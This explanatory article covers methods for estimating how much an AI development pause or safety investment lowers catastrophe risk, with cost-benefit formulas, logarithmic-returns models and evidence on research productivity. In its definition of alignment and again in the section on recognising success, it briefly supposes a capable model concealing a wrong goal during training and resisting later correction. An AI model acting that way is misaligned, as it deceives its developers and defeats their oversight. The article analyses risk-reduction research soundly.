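# Estimating how much a pause or safety investment reduces AI catastrophe risk

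## What the estimate measures and how it enters a cost-benefit analysis

Advanced artificial intelligence may one day be able to kill a large part of humanity or take control of the future from humans. The two main ways governments, companies and charitable funders can make this less likely are to fund research that makes AI systems safer and to slow the development of the most powerful systems. Whether either is worth the cost depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts can't measure that reduction by comparing years with and without a pause. They have to assemble the estimate from parts.

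The problem became a practical one on 30 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress to make the whole industry slow down. A six-week delay presumably has some effect on the risk, but the effect could be tiny, and the delay could even increase the risk.

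### Terms

Writers use "AI catastrophe" to mean different events. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and, following the philosopher Toby Ord, an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. An AI takeover that left most people alive but permanently powerless would be existential but not global in this sense, while a disaster that killed 5 billion people would be global but not existential if civilisation later recovered. An analyst can use either definition, as long as the risk and the value of avoiding it refer to the same event.

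Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train a system by rewarding some outputs over others, and it can learn something other than what they intended. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a model that researchers trained on a video game, where it won by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. That is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a far more capable system could learn the wrong goal, conceal it during training and resist correction later.

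A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Safety investment is money or staff time spent on lowering the risk through alignment research, testing, monitoring and security against theft. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying the most capable systems. Amodei would not call Anthropic's policy a pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". For estimation, a slowdown differs from a halt only in degree, because both gain time and leave rivals free to use it.

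### The identity

The calculation at the centre of a cost-benefit analysis is short:

*net benefit = risk reduction × value of avoiding catastrophe − cost*

The risk reduction is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the action (the baseline risk) minus the probability if somebody does. A research programme mostly costs money, whereas a pause mostly delays the benefits of AI, which can be a large loss. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented.

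In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) bases the value of reducing risk on the roughly $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones concludes that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

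This result depends on how much of the risk the programme removes. Spending 5% of GDP a year for twenty years adds up to one year's GDP, so 5% is roughly the break-even budget for a programme that removes the whole 1% risk. If it removes only a tenth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points, the benefit falls to $10,000 per person and the break-even budget falls to 0.5% of GDP a year. If it removes a hundredth, the figures are $1,000 and 0.05%. A tenfold error in the risk reduction therefore changes the justified budget tenfold, and it can also turn a net benefit into a net loss. A programme that costs $5,000 per person has a net benefit of $5,000 per person if it removes 0.1 points, but a net loss of $4,000 if it removes 0.01.

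Jones puts a price on a person's risk of dying, while most forecasts of AI risk give the probability of a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of at most 9 billion, so a person's risk of dying in one is at least five ninths of the probability that it happens. At Jones's prices, a one-percentage-point fall in the probability of catastrophe is therefore worth at least about $56,000 per person, and $100,000 only if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Neither calculation needs to count future generations. Counting them would enormously raise the value of reducing the risk, but would not change the estimate of how much the risk falls.

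### What kind of reduction

Ord puts the existential risk from AI over a century at 10%, which is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 times a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. If an advocate says a policy "cuts AI risk by 5%", that could mean a cut of five percentage points, from 10% to 5%, or a relative cut of 5%, from 10% to 9.5%. The two readings differ by a factor of ten, the same size of error that turned a good programme into a bad one above. A relative figure also means little without a baseline. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment from AI, and on that baseline the same relative cut is worth half as much.

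The period matters too. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk over a century, and get 1.85% per decade by assuming that the risk is the same in every decade. They doubt that assumption themselves, because the critical period for AI may be more than a decade away. (Or it may be now, as many people at the frontier labs have come to think.)

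A funder needs to know the marginal effect, which is the reduction in risk from one more unit of money or time, given how much others will spend or how long they will wait anyway. This can be much smaller than the average effect. Suppose the first $1 billion of alignment research lowers the risk by two percentage points and the second by half a point. The average is 1.25 points per billion, but if the pattern holds, the third billion will lower the risk by less than half a point. A funder who used the average to evaluate the third billion would overestimate its effect by a factor of more than 2.5. How quickly the marginal effect shrinks depends on the shape of the returns curve, and the usual first guess is that returns are logarithmic.

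An analyst estimating the effect of a pause can easily mistake postponed risk for removed risk. If a pause delays the launch of a dangerous system from 2030 to 2031 and changes nothing else, it removes no risk, but an analyst who measures the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 will record a large drop.

Postponement still has some value, because people live in the meantime. If 8 billion people face a 10% chance of extinction, delaying the danger by a year without changing the odds adds 800 million expected years of life. Removing one percentage point of the risk saves 80 million lives in expectation, or 3.2 billion years of life if each person has forty years left. A year's delay is therefore worth about as much as removing a quarter of a point. Its relative value is far lower for someone who also counts future generations, because an extinction that comes a year later prevents nearly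 as many future lives.

Amodei argues for slowing down on the grounds that it could remove risk. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", provided developers use the time to advance alignment. The evidence on whether this would happen is mixed, so analysts should not simply assume it in their estimates.

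### The factors

Analysts rarely guess the risk reduction in one go. They break it into pieces that are easier to think about. For safety spending the usual pieces are these:

*risk reduction = baseline risk × share that research can touch × progress bought × part that others would not have supplied*

The second factor is needed because research cannot reduce some of the risk. Shulman and Thornley name economic and geopolitical rivalry as one source of risk, since companies and nations may cut corners in a race. A better alignment technique does not help if the winner skips it. Progress bought is the fraction of the risk within research's reach that the extra work eliminates. The last factor adjusts for work that would have been done anyway. A grant that pays for a researcher whom Google would otherwise have hired to do the same work reduces the risk very little, however good the work is.

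For a pause, the pieces are different:

*risk reduction ≈ baseline risk × safety progress rate × effective delay, corrected for rivals' reactions*

Effective delay is how much later dangerous capabilities first arrive anywhere in the world, which is usually less than the length of the pause. The safety progress rate is the proportion by which a year of further work reduces the risk of launching advanced AI. Multiplying the two is good enough for a short delay, but over several years, each year's progress applies only to the risk that remains.

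Rivals' reactions enter as a correction rather than as another factor between zero and one because they can make the total negative. Shulman and Thornley describe a winner's curse in which, all else equal, the actors who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy. A careful lab that stops may therefore leave the field to less careful ones. Amodei expects some pressure in the other direction, because competitors have a reason to copy a safety practice that attracts recruits and customers to Anthropic.

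These formulas ensure that the analyst has not forgotten anything and show where two people disagree, but they do not describe how the world works. Their factors are not independent, so multiplying a best guess for each can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, alignment might be equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the baseline risk is 30% and a research programme removes 2% of that risk, or 0.6 percentage points. If it is easy, the baseline is 2% and the programme removes 40% of it, or 0.8 points. The expected reduction is 0.7 points. Someone who averages the baselines (16%) and the effects (21%) before multiplying them gets almost 3.4 points, nearly five times too much. It is safer to describe a few whole scenarios, calculate the reduction in each and then average the results.

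Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. If he is right, the rate of safety progress during a pause depends on when the pause happens, so an estimate for one year does not apply to another.

### Stating the action and its counterfactual

None of the factors has a definite value until the analyst specifies who acts, when and for how long, what stops, and what continues. The analyst also needs to describe the counterfactual, which is what would happen without the action, including what everyone else would do.

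Anthropic's delay is better specified than most, though it still leaves much to be worked out. It involves one company, which moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei, its CEO, recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

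The effect of a pause depends just as much on what work continues. Amodei says that smaller-scale research and development will go on and let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (TechCrunch, excerpted by Slashdot in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). Anthropic's own delay is therefore shorter than the calendar delay, though he does not say there by how much. The worldwide delay is likely to be shorter still, because Anthropic's pause does not require its competitors to stop. Amodei notes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

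The counterfactual is even harder to specify because the episode is both a pause and a safety investment. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the staff would have moved even with pretraining starting in November, their work is not an effect of the delay, and an analyst who attributes it to the delay and also counts the reassignment separately counts it twice. If they would not have moved, the delay and the reassignment should be assessed as one action and compared with a scenario in which pretraining starts in November, security is weaker and the same people are still building capabilities.

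Legislative proposals leave more details unspecified. Amodei wants a law under which a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days. That wording does not specify how much greater the capabilities must be to trigger the wait. The restriction applies to the new model, so if developers may keep using the previous one in the meantime, they lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress. Three members of Congress are preparing a bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", as the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The members, who were still seeking advice on the text, said that the authority would apply when models pose "a serious and immediate danger". They did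 not say in the announcement what would count as such a danger, how long a stop would last, or whether it would cover training as well as use.

Some proposals ask for the ability to pause but not yet for a pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It doesn't specify how long a pause would last or what would trigger it. To estimate what such tools are worth, an analyst needs the probability that governments would ever use them and the effect of the resulting pause. The analyst has to invent at least two or three versions of that pause before estimating its effect.

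## Logarithmic returns: estimating progress when difficulty is unknown

For safety spending, the hardest factor to estimate is how much progress the money buys. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month. People can estimate the cost of an ordinary project from what similar work cost in the past, but nobody has aligned a superhuman AI, so there is no close precedent.

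Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) a way to make estimates for one-off problems whose difficulty is unknown even to an order of magnitude. Examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it doesn't belong in this group because a planner could work out roughly what it would cost.

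### One problem of unknown difficulty

In the model, each problem has a difficulty D, which is the total amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, so the analyst needs a probability distribution for it. Cotton-Barratt considers cases where the analyst would put no more than about 30% probability on D falling in any tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion.

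The simplest distribution for such a case is log-uniform between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. Every tenfold range between x and y is then equally likely, and so is every doubling. On a logarithmic scale the distribution looks like a flat box of width ln(y/x). Spending z covers the part of the box from x to z, which has width ln(z/x), so:

*chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)*

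Each doubling of z adds ln 2 to the numerator, and therefore adds the same chance of success wherever the doubling starts. These are logarithmic returns. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is the slope of the curve:

*marginal chance at z = 1 / (z ln(y/x))*

A dollar added to a total of $10 billion therefore does a tenth as much as a dollar added to $1 billion.

Suppose that, before work begins, the cost of solving alignment could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 trillion, with a 20% chance for each of the five tenfold ranges, so this distribution passes the 30% test. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) Once the field has spent $3 billion, the chance that it has succeeded is ln(300)/ln(100,000), or about 50%.

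Now suppose it has spent the $3 billion and has not succeeded. D must be more than $3 billion, so the analyst cuts off the box to the left of that point and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to one again. The box now has width ln(y/z), which gives:

*marginal chance after spending z without success = 1 / (z ln(y/z))*

In the example, ln(y/z) is 5.81. The next doubling, from $3 billion to $6 billion, succeeds with probability 0.693/5.81, or about 12%. The next $100 million succeeds with probability 0.1/(3 × 5.81), or about 0.57%. Without the update, that probability would have been 0.29%.

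The lower bound x has dropped out of the formula, so the analyst only has to guess the upper bound y. The result is not very sensitive to this guess because y enters through a logarithm. Raising y a thousandfold, from $100 billion to $100 trillion, lowers the chance for the next doubling by a factor of about three, from 20% to 7%.

### What the failure so far implies

With this update, the field's prospects oddly look better the longer it fails, because the model assumes that a trillion dollars is certain to be enough. The estimated chance of success in the next doubling of spending would be 20% after $30 billion without success and 58% after $300 billion. The model is therefore unreliable near the trillion-dollar cap, but the distortion is much smaller at $3 billion.

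A distribution without a cap avoids this. Cotton-Barratt describes an analyst who knows nothing about the scale of the difficulty and so uses a prior that looks the same at every scale. After the field has spent z without success, that analyst's beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds some larger amount t is (z/t)^α. The shape parameter α sets how fast large difficulties become unlikely, and the marginal chance is:

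*marginal chance after spending z without success (Pareto) = α / z*

The 1/z factor remains, but α replaces 1/ln(y/z). The probability of success during the next doubling is now 1 − 2^−α, however long the field has gone without success. Setting α to 0.17 gives the same 0.57% chance of success from the next $100 million and an 11% chance from the next doubling, but it also gives a 37% chance that a trillion dollars is not enough.

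α is hard to choose. If it is 1, the next doubling has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and the next $100 million is worth almost six times as much. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of problems that people have solved, but that sample omits the problems they failed to solve, so it would probably make alignment look too easy. The box has the advantage that most people will find it easier to form an opinion about a cap than about a shape parameter like α.

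Both versions assume that a solution exists. Replying to a reader who raised this on a cross-post of the Global Priorities Project essay, Cotton-Barratt recommended multiplying the result by one's current probability that the problem is solvable. That probability should fall as failures accumulate. In the example, someone who began 80% confident that alignment was solvable should now be 67% confident, because the field had a 50% chance of succeeding by now if it was solvable. The chance of success in the next doubling then drops from 12% to 8%.

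The total spent may also be the wrong thing to update on. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who doesn't know whether a problem is easy or hard and can pursue many approaches, some of which will never work. When an attempt fails, the researcher can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. The odds then depend on how much effort each approach has received as well as on the total. If most of the $3 billion went into one doomed approach, the failure is only weak evidence that alignment is hard, but it is much stronger evidence if researchers spread the money over fifty approaches.

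In Wu's model, continued failure makes the researcher more pessimistic about the difficulty, whereas the capped box makes the next doubling look more promising. Wu also finds that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones, so an analyst should not assume that money returned to an old approach is wasted.

This method also requires that the field can recognise success, and alignment may not meet that condition. Engineers would know if they had built a working fusion reactor. But a capable model might conceal a wrong goal during training, so alignment researchers could think they had a solution when they didn't, or have one without being able to show that it works. If nobody could recognise success, the analyst would have learned nothing from the first $3 billion and should use 0.29% for the next $100 million. If researchers would certainly have recognised it, the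 figure is 0.57%. The right figure is presumably in between.

### Money that others will spend before the deadline

Even 0.57% is usually far too high for a funder to use, because other people will keep spending on the problem after the grant. How this later spending changes the estimate depends on whether the problem has a deadline.

Extra money for fusion research mainly brings a solution forward, because fusion has no deadline and, as *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) observes, solvable research problems are likely to be solved eventually. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times today's total. An extra dollar then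 yields about $22, which is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100).

Alignment does have a deadline, because a solution that arrives after somebody has lost control of a misaligned system is too late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, therefore makes the marginal chance inversely proportional to all the resources that the problem will receive before the solution is needed. If S is that total, then:

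*marginal chance with a deadline = 1 / (S ln(y/z))*

Suppose others will raise total spending from $3 billion to $30 billion before the deadline. The extra $100 million then makes a difference only if D lies between $30 billion and $30.1 billion, because others will solve the problem without it if D is lower, and it will not be enough if D is higher. The probability that D falls in that range is 0.1/(30 × 5.81), or about 0.06%, a tenth of the earlier figure.

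To convert these chances into risk reductions, assume that launching advanced AI carries a 12% risk of catastrophe if alignment is unsolved and a 2% risk if it is solved, and that developers use the solution once they have it. Solving alignment then lowers the risk by ten percentage points. If nobody else spends anything more, the baseline risk is 12%, and the extra $100 million lowers it by about 0.057 points. If others spend the further $27 billion, they have a 40% chance of solving alignment themselves, so the baseline risk is 8%, and the extra $100 million lowers it by about 0.0057 points.

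At Jones's prices, a one-point reduction is worth at least about $56,000 per person, so 0.0057 points is worth about $320 to each American, while the $100 million grant costs each of them about 30 cents. Because the benefit is about a thousand times the cost, the deadline correction doesn't change whether the grant is worth making. But it can easily change which of two grants is better, and it matters more when the sums are much larger.

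The correction assumes that others spend the same amount whatever the funder does. Cotton-Barratt also tries assuming that work attracts more work, so that a field with 1% more work done today still has 1% more at the deadline. The extra $100 million is 3.3% of the $3 billion spent so far, so by the deadline it would have grown into an extra $1 billion, and its chance of making the difference would return to about 0.57%. If other funders instead respond to the grant by giving less, the chance falls below 0.06%. The assumption about how others respond therefore changes the estimate by about a factor of ten.

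The date of the deadline is also unknown, so the analyst should average the chance that the extra money matters across possible deadlines, rather than average the spending. If total spending by the deadline is equally likely to be $6 billion or $30 billion, the extra $100 million has a 0.29% chance of mattering in the first case and 0.06% in the second, for an average of 0.17%. Putting the average spending of $18 billion into the formula gives only 0.10%. Five sixths of the value comes from the early deadline, where others have less time to do the work.

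Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning in 2015 to compare work on the scenario where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work on the scenario where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The median estimates from colleagues at the institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario 3.3 times as valuable. But the estimates for resources alone ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Under the assumption that work attracts more work, work on the later scenario instead came out about 1.5 times as valuable.

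The same curve gives a first guess at the effect of a pause. If the field is spending $10 billion a year when the deadline arrives, a year of effective delay raises total spending from $30 billion to $40 billion. The chance that D lies in that range is ln(4/3)/5.81, or 5%, and the risk falls by half a percentage point. This treats a year of delay only as a year of additional spending and ignores rivals and anything researchers could learn only from more capable models.

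### A field of many problems

Alignment may be several problems rather than one. Its research areas include detecting deception, understanding what happens inside models, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and some of these could succeed while others fail. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field like this should also show roughly logarithmic returns, and that observers could see them afterwards in what the field had achieved. In the single-problem model, the smooth curve describes only the analyst's uncertainty, because the problem is either solved or unsolved.

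The argument needs three assumptions about the problems in the field. Their difficulties must be spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, the harder ones must not be systematically more or less valuable, and no single discovery can dwarf the rest. (If one might, Cotton-Barratt suggests going back to the single-problem model.)

Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. If a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million, then solving the three groups costs about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before and yields about the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic.

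Real researchers don't know the difficulties exactly, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes. Perfectly informed researchers would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of cost. When difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and benefit does not, those ratios vary as widely as difficulty does, and the same argument applies. Researchers who knew nothing would divide their resources equally among all the problems and work on them in parallel.

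A numerical example shows how much the order matters. It has 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1 and each of the others is 5% harder than the last, so the hardest has a difficulty of about 125. Solving all of them takes 2,610 units. (Cotton-Barratt gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem.) Because the problems are equally valuable, the best order is to solve the easiest first.

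| Total resources spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

When the easiest problems are tackled first, each doubling of resources from 200 to 1,600 units solves 13 or 14 more problems, almost exactly as the logarithmic rule predicts. When the problems are worked on in parallel, the same doublings solve 17, 18 and then 22 more, so returns diminish more slowly than the rule predicts. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because each solved problem frees resources for those that remain. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the distortion matters much in practice, since researchers in most fields find new questions as they answer old ones.

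An analyst who adopts the field model has to drop the update for failure. That update belongs to the single-problem model, where spending the first $3 billion showed only that D is larger than $3 billion. In the field model, the same spending solved the easier problems, and any estimate of the present baseline risk should already reflect that progress.

Suppose research could still remove ten percentage points of risk, spread evenly over the 8.4 doublings between $3 billion and $1 trillion. Each doubling then removes 1.2 points, and an extra $100 million on top of $30 billion removes 0.0057 points. The expected reduction is the same as before, but the funder now gets a tiny, dependable reduction instead of a one-in-1,700 chance of removing all ten points. That reduction depends on each solved problem removing its own share of the risk. If a single unsolved problem is enough to cause a catastrophe,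 solving 90 out of 100 may achieve very little.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders make this kind of estimate with a simpler tool, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to *ITN framework* (2022), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014:

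*importance = good done / share of the problem solved*

*tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources*

*neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollar*

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. This holds by definition, whatever the shape of the returns curve. The framework is only a shortcut if tractability stays about the same as a field grows, which is why it relies on logarithmic returns. In Cotton-Barratt's derivation, tractability is p/ln(y/z), where z is spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y.

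The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularized the framework. Since the revision described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), it has measured tractability, which it calls solvability, as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The scoring table in its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* runs from 100% per doubling down to 0.01%.

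In the alignment example, importance is ten percentage points and tractability is 12% per doubling. Adding $100 million to $3 billion, a 3.3% increase, gives a 0.57% chance of success. Under logarithmic returns, the first few percent of a doubling are worth more than the last few, so for a small increase the analyst has to divide the figure per doubling by ln 2, or 0.69, before multiplying by the percentage increase. Multiplying 12% by 3.3% without this correction gives 0.40%.

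Measuring neglectedness can introduce a much bigger error. 80,000 Hours scores it by current annual spending and says it has no general way to allow for large differences in future effort. For a problem with a deadline, the relevant figure is total spending by the deadline. The extra $100 million is 10% of the budget of a field that spends $1 billion a year, but only 0.33% of the $30 billion the field will have received by the deadline. Using the 10% with a tractability figure meant for the 0.33% would overstate the effect thirtyfold.

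80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast. Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that tractability varies less than people think. Kwa takes as typical a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would have a 1% chance, so ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in resources, would give only about a 10% chance of a solution. Few solvable problems seem that difficult. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare, at least among those that are still important and neglected. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling, a hundredfold range, whereas the 80,000 Hours table allows for a 10,000-fold range.

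The box model supports the lower end of Kwa's range. For a doubling of spending to have only a 1% chance of success, the highest plausible difficulty would have to be 2^100 times what the field has already spent, which is more money than could ever exist. But the argument depends on returns being logarithmic, and Kwa excludes problems that may be impossible and problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. Some alignment researchers think the core of their problem belongs in the second group.

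A hundredfold range is also still very wide for a cost-benefit analysis. If $30 billion arrives before the deadline and ten points of risk are at stake, an extra $100 million lowers the risk by 0.0005 points at 1% per doubling and by 0.05 points at 100% per doubling. Kwa's lower limit applies only to those ten points, which the example assumes research can remove. Two more points remain even after alignment is solved, so an analyst who assumes at least 1% per doubling for "AI risk" as a whole will count reductions that alignment research cannot deliver.

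## When logarithmic returns fail, and which curves replace them

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when an analyst knows very little about how hard a problem is. An analyst who knows more can often make a better estimate, which can be very different from the logarithmic one.

### Where the assumption breaks

When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Under logarithmic returns, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million should have been worth as much as raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion. But $2 million could not have paid for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, so that doubling was worth almost nothing. Early money sometimes helps by attracting later money, but here governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million anyway.

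An AI safety project is likely to have a known minimum cost if somebody can write a budget for it. Engineers can price a secure data centre from its components, but nobody can do that for an undiscovered alignment technique. If a security upgrade costs at least $2 billion and a lab has $500 million for it, another $100 million only helps if the lab also gets the remaining $1.4 billion.

For some tasks, returns barely diminish. Hauling away a huge pile of rubbish costs about the same per tonne throughout, unless there are so many trucks that they get in each other's way. Checking code for familiar security flaws may be similar, and an analyst could tell by seeing whether the cost per flaw stays steady as the volume grows. For such tasks, the right measure is the share of the job that each dollar completes, regardless of how much others have already spent. If alignment spending kept removing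 0.057 percentage points of risk per $100 million, as it does at the start of the running example, another $17.4 billion would remove all ten points. But even if the cost per flaw is steady, the cost of each further reduction in risk will rise if engineers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

A problem may also be impossible to solve, in which case the true curve is flat. Physicists don't work on teleportation because it may be physically impossible and nobody knows where to start. In alignment, the warning signs would be a proof that some guarantee is unattainable, or a research programme whose researchers cannot name an experiment whose success would count as progress.

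Something similar happens when a problem is solvable but its outcome is already settled. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a city council bill. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, they will follow a mayor who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The campaigner gives the bill even odds in both cases, but campaigning is worth much more in the first. Likewise, a 50% risk of AI catastrophe could mean that the outcome is finely balanced, or that alignment is either so easy that developers will succeed anyway or so hard that they will fail whatever funders do. Forethought concludes that this possibility is a real but modest reason to expect less from work on making the future flourish, which is the subject of its paper.

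Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can also break down near the beginning or end of a field. New fields have few teachers and few shared tools, so each addition can make everyone else more productive. One guess is that returns in AI safety rose over roughly the first $100 million or the first hundred people. The field as a whole is well past that, but a new subfield might not be. An analyst could check whether output per person rises as the subfield grows, or whether good applicants have nobody with time to supervise them. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) offers some evidence of rising returns within research groups, finding them at some sizes in a survey of German groups from three fields. This supports enlarging a small team more than enlarging a whole field.

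Finally, one discovery may be worth more than all the others combined. *Economic returns of research* (Sornette and Zajdenweber, 1998) applies a Pareto law to research, under which a few projects can account for most of the total value. The average return on past projects is then a poor guide to the next one. To check for this in AI safety, an analyst could list the protections that labs use and trace each to its origin. If most of them came from one or two ideas, the single-problem model from the previous section fits better than a smooth curve for the field.

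### How good the evidence is

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites some empirical support for the theory from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research.

Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* reports. That compounds to a roughly hundredfold fall by 2010, the figure given in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Logarithmic returns would explain this fall if cumulative spending rose about a hundredfold over the same period, but stricter approval rules could also cause it without good ideas becoming scarcer. Approvals per dollar recovered modestly after 2010, but each new drug had fewer eligible patients, so approvals overstate the improvement.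 A count of published safety techniques could overstate progress in the same way.

On an experience curve, an industry's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. The returns are logarithmic only if progress is measured in percentage reductions. Suppose each doubling of safety spending removed 11% of the risk that research could still remove. If that risk started at ten percentage points, the first three doublings would remove 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 points. Returns measured in percentage points, the unit used in a cost-benefit analysis, would therefore diminish faster than logarithmically.

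In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that scientific output grows with the logarithm of effort. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The law held except in the disciplines' early phases, when output grew more like the square root of effort. The relation between manpower and first-rate contributors also fluctuated widely, so the law may be a poor guide to any particular decade. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas and theorems instead of first-rate contributors, returns were constant or increasing.

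The best-known later evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the number of researchers. For the US economy, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth fell by less than half. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

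Chip progress fits the logarithmic rule quite well when measured in doublings of density, because density doubled at a steady pace while research effort grew roughly exponentially. But density doubled about twenty times while annual research effort doubled only about four times. Even if safety research follows a curve of the same shape, we can't tell from these data how much risk each doubling of effort removes.

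The choice of measure can also decide whether returns diminish at all. According to an OECD essay, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Research productivity was therefore constant when measured in bushels but fell by a third when measured in percentage growth, because 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of the 1980 yield but only 1% of the 2008 yield. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports that research aimed at corn yields has grown between 6-fold and more than 20-fold over about half a century, depending on how broadly it is counted. On those figures, productivity has fallen in bushels too.

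Clancy also describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu on machine learning, the field closest to AI safety. The number of researchers in computer vision rose about tenfold, but progress on the benchmarks did not speed up.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes what the decline means. It finds that US firms now get more patents per unit of research input than they used to. Growth in labour productivity is still correlated with growth in patents, but the average productivity growth that patents don't account for has declined. If this is right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity has little to do with research. An analyst of AI safety should therefore estimate separately how many techniques safety spending produces and how much risk those techniques remove.

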